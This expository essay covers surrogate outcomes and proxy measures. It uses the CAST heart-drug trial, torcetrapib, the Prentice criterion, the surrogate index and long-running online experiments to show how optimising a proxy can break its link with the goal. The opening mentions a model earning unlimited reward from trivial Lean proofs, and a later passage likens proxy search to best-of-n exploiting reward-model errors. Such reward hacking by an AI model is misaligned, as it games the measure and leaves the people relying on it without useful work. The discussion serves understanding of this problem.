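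After OpenAI's October release, some enthusiasts wanted AI to translate all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If a laboratory rewarded a model for every new theorem that Lean accepts, the model could earn unlimited reward by proving statements such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These are correct but trivial, so a laboratory that wanted useful mathematics would still need people, or another proxy, to choose which statements are worth proving.

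## Surrogate outcomes in medicine and social policy

The effects of a medical treatment or a job-training programme may take years to appear, so researchers often rely on a *surrogate outcome*, a proxy measured early in place of a later outcome, such as cholesterol instead of heart attacks. Medicine has a long record of testing these proxies in randomised trials that also count heart attacks and deaths.

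### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, describe these beats as a risk factor for death that doctors often treated with drugs. Treating them seemed reasonable because extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping blood.

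American regulators approved one of the drugs, flecainide, in 1985 to treat a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Safety data had already linked it to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack saved lives.

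Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly to see who responded. Patients entered the main trial only if the drugs suppressed their extra heartbeats. The trial then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The drugs had already improved the proxy in everyone who took part. The table shows deaths over an average of ten months among patients assigned to flecainide, a similar drug called encainide, or placebo.

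| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989 but kept testing a third drug, moricizine. According to the trial record published by Veeva, they stopped that part too in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

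Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them doesn't necessarily prevent it. A damaged heart may produce extra beats and also be more likely to fail, and a drug that removes the beats leaves the damage in place. The drugs also act on the heart's whole electrical system, so they can set off the fatal rhythms they were meant to prevent. CAST can't show whether the extra beats were harmless in themselves or whether suppressing them did some good that the drugs' other effects outweighed. Either way, this is a causal Goodhart effect, in which acting on a measure breaks its link with the goal.

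A trial that focuses on the surrogate can miss such harm. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of another drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose heartbeats the researchers could still record in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the trial to study survival. The heartbeat comparison left out the patients who had died, some of whom may have had the worst irregularities.

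### Cholesterol drugs with opposite results

Cholesterol has a better record as a proxy. People with high LDL cholesterol have more heart disease, and statins lower LDL. In a trial of 20,536 high-risk people, a statin that lowered LDL by 1 mmol/L reduced deaths from vascular disease by about a sixth and other major vascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, by about a quarter. *The effects of cholesterol lowering with simvastatin on cause-specific mortality* reports that the benefit was similar whether LDL fell from 4 to 3 mmol/L or from 3 to 2.

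Pooled results from many trials fit this pattern. *Atherosclerotic plaque, cardiovascular risk, and lipid-lowering strategies*, a 2025 review, found that larger reductions in LDL went with larger reductions in a combined measure of heart attacks, strokes, cardiovascular deaths and related events. According to *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline*, two other kinds of drug, ezetimibe and PCSK9 inhibitors, lower LDL in different ways and also reduce cardiovascular events. These drugs have little in common apart from their effect on LDL, which makes it more likely that LDL is a cause of heart disease as well as a marker.

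Torcetrapib seemed even more promising because it lowered LDL cholesterol and raised HDL cholesterol, and people with higher HDL tend to have less heart disease. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 people either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% in the torcetrapib group. But the risk of a major cardiovascular event was 25% higher than with the statin alone, and the risk of death was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The organisers stopped the trial early.

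Based on the statin results, one would have predicted a benefit. Before the trial, patients took enough of the statin to bring their LDL below about 2.6 mmol/L, so the 24.9% fall was at most about 0.65 mmol/L. If lowering LDL had the same effect as in the simvastatin trial, that fall would mean up to 17% fewer major events.

Nobody has fully explained why torcetrapib harmed patients. The drug raised blood pressure, but patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose blood pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) regard the harm as probably specific to torcetrapib, not common to all drugs that block the same protein. In blood samples from the trial, the levels of 200 of the 986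 proteins they could analyse had changed after three months. A drug that affects so many proteins can improve the proxy while harming the patient in several other ways.

Niacin falls between these extremes. It lowers LDL and raises HDL, but adding it to statins did not reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths in two large trials, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*. Lower LDL can therefore accompany a benefit, no benefit or serious harm, depending on how a drug lowers it.

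### The Prentice criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a person's surrogate outcome, learning whether they received the treatment must tell us nothing more about their final outcome. In symbols,

*W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*,

where *W* is the treatment, *Y* the final outcome, *S* the surrogate and *X* the person's characteristics before treatment. The sign ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

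If LDL met this condition for a statin, people with the same characteristics and the same LDL after treatment would have the same risk of a heart attack whether or not they took the drug. LDL and HDL together clearly failed it for torcetrapib, because the drug improved both but raised the risk. A surrogate can therefore meet the condition for one drug and fail it for another.

A surrogate can fail because the treatment also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. In an extreme case, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*, the treatment improves the surrogate, and an improved surrogate is associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes outcomes worse. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, a drug suppresses extra heartbeats in most patients but adds 4 percentage points to everyone's risk of death.

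| Group | Deaths with few extra beats | Deaths with many extra beats | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 52 |
| Drug, as the surrogate predicts | 16 of 800 (2%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 28 |
| Drug, actual result | 48 of 800 (6%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 68 |

The surrogate predicts that the drug will cut deaths by almost half, but deaths rise by about a third. In both groups, patients with few extra heartbeats have a lower risk of death, so studying either group alone would not reveal the problem.

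The paradox can also arise when the entire effect passes through the surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden differences between people can make the surrogate look more useful than it is. Suppose half of an app's users are loyal, visit five times a week and have a 90% chance of staying. The others visit once a week and have a 40% chance. Each extra visit then seems to raise the chance of staying by 12.5 percentage points. If reminders make everyone visit once more a week, the predicted share who stay rises from 65% to 77.5%. But if the extra visit annoys people and lowers their chance of staying by 5 points, the real share falls to 60%.

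### Checking a surrogate across many trials

Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing whole trials instead of individuals. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the final outcome in each trial, then check across trials whether the first effect predicts the second. Because each trial assigned its treatment at random, differences between people, such as loyalty, don't distort the estimated effects.

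Chance can still create a false correlation between the estimated effects on a surrogate and on the final outcome. A treatment group whose users happen to be more active will score higher on both early and late activity. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, suggest demonstrating this by shuffling the records of who received each treatment. The shuffled experiments have no real effects, yet the estimated effects on the two measures still rise and fall together. One remedy is to split each experiment in two and measure the effect on the surrogate in one half and the effect on the final outcome in the other.

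### Combining several short-term measures

A single surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. Their method uses an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures, along with a separate dataset that recorded the same measures and the long-term outcome. The second dataset is used to estimate

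*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

the average long-term outcome for people with short-term results *s* and characteristics *x*. This is the *surrogate index*. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the experiment's treatment and control groups.

For example, suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra maths point and 1 percentage point higher for each extra reading point, the estimated effect of smaller classes on that chance is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

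The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Apart from the recorded characteristics, nothing connects who received the treatment with how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy.** The short-term measures together meet the Prentice criterion.
- **Comparability.** People with the same characteristics and short-term results have the same long-term prospects in both datasets.

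Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome, so researchers with only these data can't test the last two assumptions. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on a programme whose long-term results they already knew.

### Nine years of job-training results

In the 1980s, California's GAIN programme helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed their employment for nine years. Over that period, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

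Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the early ones. They built the index from employment, earnings and welfare receipt among 13,725 people in three other places, without using who had been in the programme. The table compares the index with a simpler estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

| Quarters of data used | Simple estimate (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
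|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect, while the simple estimate was almost twice as large because the programme's early benefits later faded. Both are sensible proxies based on early employment, but the choice between them greatly changed the estimate.

But someone without the later results would not have known that six quarters were enough. With one quarter of data, the index was far too low, and Athey and colleagues found clear violations of surrogacy when they used three quarters or fewer. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Over the nine years, the employment rate of Riverside residents was about 1 percentage point lower than that of similar people elsewhere. This caused little error because a constant difference affects the treatment and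 control groups equally and cancels out.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions. The six-quarter data are compatible with any effect between −18.6 and +12.4 percentage points without the surrogacy assumption, and between −7.6 and +19.4 without comparability. Athey and colleagues propose building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that a researcher studying a new training programme could use one that had worked for similar programmes.

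### Long-running online experiments

Online companies can test surrogates on hundreds of experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 1,098 versions of Netflix's recommendation software to compare an index based on 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version was better, worse or not significantly different. Of the versions that were significantly better on the index, 79% were also significantly better after 63 days, and none were significantly worse. The index identified 65% of all the versions that were significantly better after 63 days.

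The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that always predicted "no difference" would have been right that often. The 63-day outcome was also an average that included the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement.

A more recent test was less favourable to the assumptions. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied 196 long experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. If surrogacy and comparability both held, and the relationships were linear, the effects of a change should develop over time in the same way as the underlying measures. They did not (*p* = 0.000023). Predicting each experiment's effect after 55 days from the early effects in similar past experiments was more accurate than predicting the treatment and control groups' outcomes separately. Hartog and colleagues had only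 group averages, so they could not test the usual surrogate index.

Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs, but the exceptions include changes to the quality of content:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
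| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | After a month, activity was higher by most measures | After two years, activity was lower |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above the control group's |

In each case, a company that wanted long-term use but judged the change by early use would have made the wrong decision. This failure is narrower than those in the social media engagement experiments, because long-term use is itself a form of engagement.

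*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes close to testing what happens when one proxy is swapped for another. It compares rules for choosing which customers to target and judges them by revenue over 18 months. A rule optimised for a surrogate index improved on the company's existing practice, whereas a rule optimised for revenue in the first one to six months produced no detectable improvement. The second rule may still have helped, but the result suggests that the choice between reasonable proxies can affect how well the goal is met.

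### How often do sensible proxies work?

The online results partly support the claim that most sensible proxies track the goal. When a company makes a change similar to many earlier ones, an early measure usually gets the direction of the effect right. However, the record makes early measures look somewhat more reliable than they are, because companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are very good or very bad. Long experiments therefore include few of the changes that did obvious harm.

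CAST and torcetrapib show that a plausible mechanism and a strong correlation are not enough to make a surrogate reliable. Both cases are famous because they were surprising, so they don't show how often surrogates fail.

### When an optimiser searches for new ways to raise the proxy

Past trials can validate a proxy only for the kinds of intervention they included. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index based on experiments with notifications could be very misleading for a change in ranking. They also describe "metric gaming". Suppose that in past experiments, changes that raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team could then raise activity on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a better reason to use the product.

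A search for the largest effect on a proxy tends to find interventions that raise the proxy but harm the goal, just as best-of-*n* selection tends to find the rare answers that a reward model scores far too highly. Past trials may not reveal this problem. If 1 in 100 possible interventions has this effect, a random sample of 50 trials has a 60% chance of including none of them.

Using several measures makes a proxy harder to game. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Measuring time on the seller's website as well would help expose it. An optimiser rewarded for both measures could still search for advertisements that keep people on the site without getting them to buy anything.

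The surest check is a long trial of the interventions that the optimiser selects. Researchers tested torcetrapib this way, but a large online platform may run more than 10,000 experiments a year and can't follow each one for months. It can instead keep a random group of users on the old version while everyone else receives all the changes, then compare the two groups on the long-term outcome.
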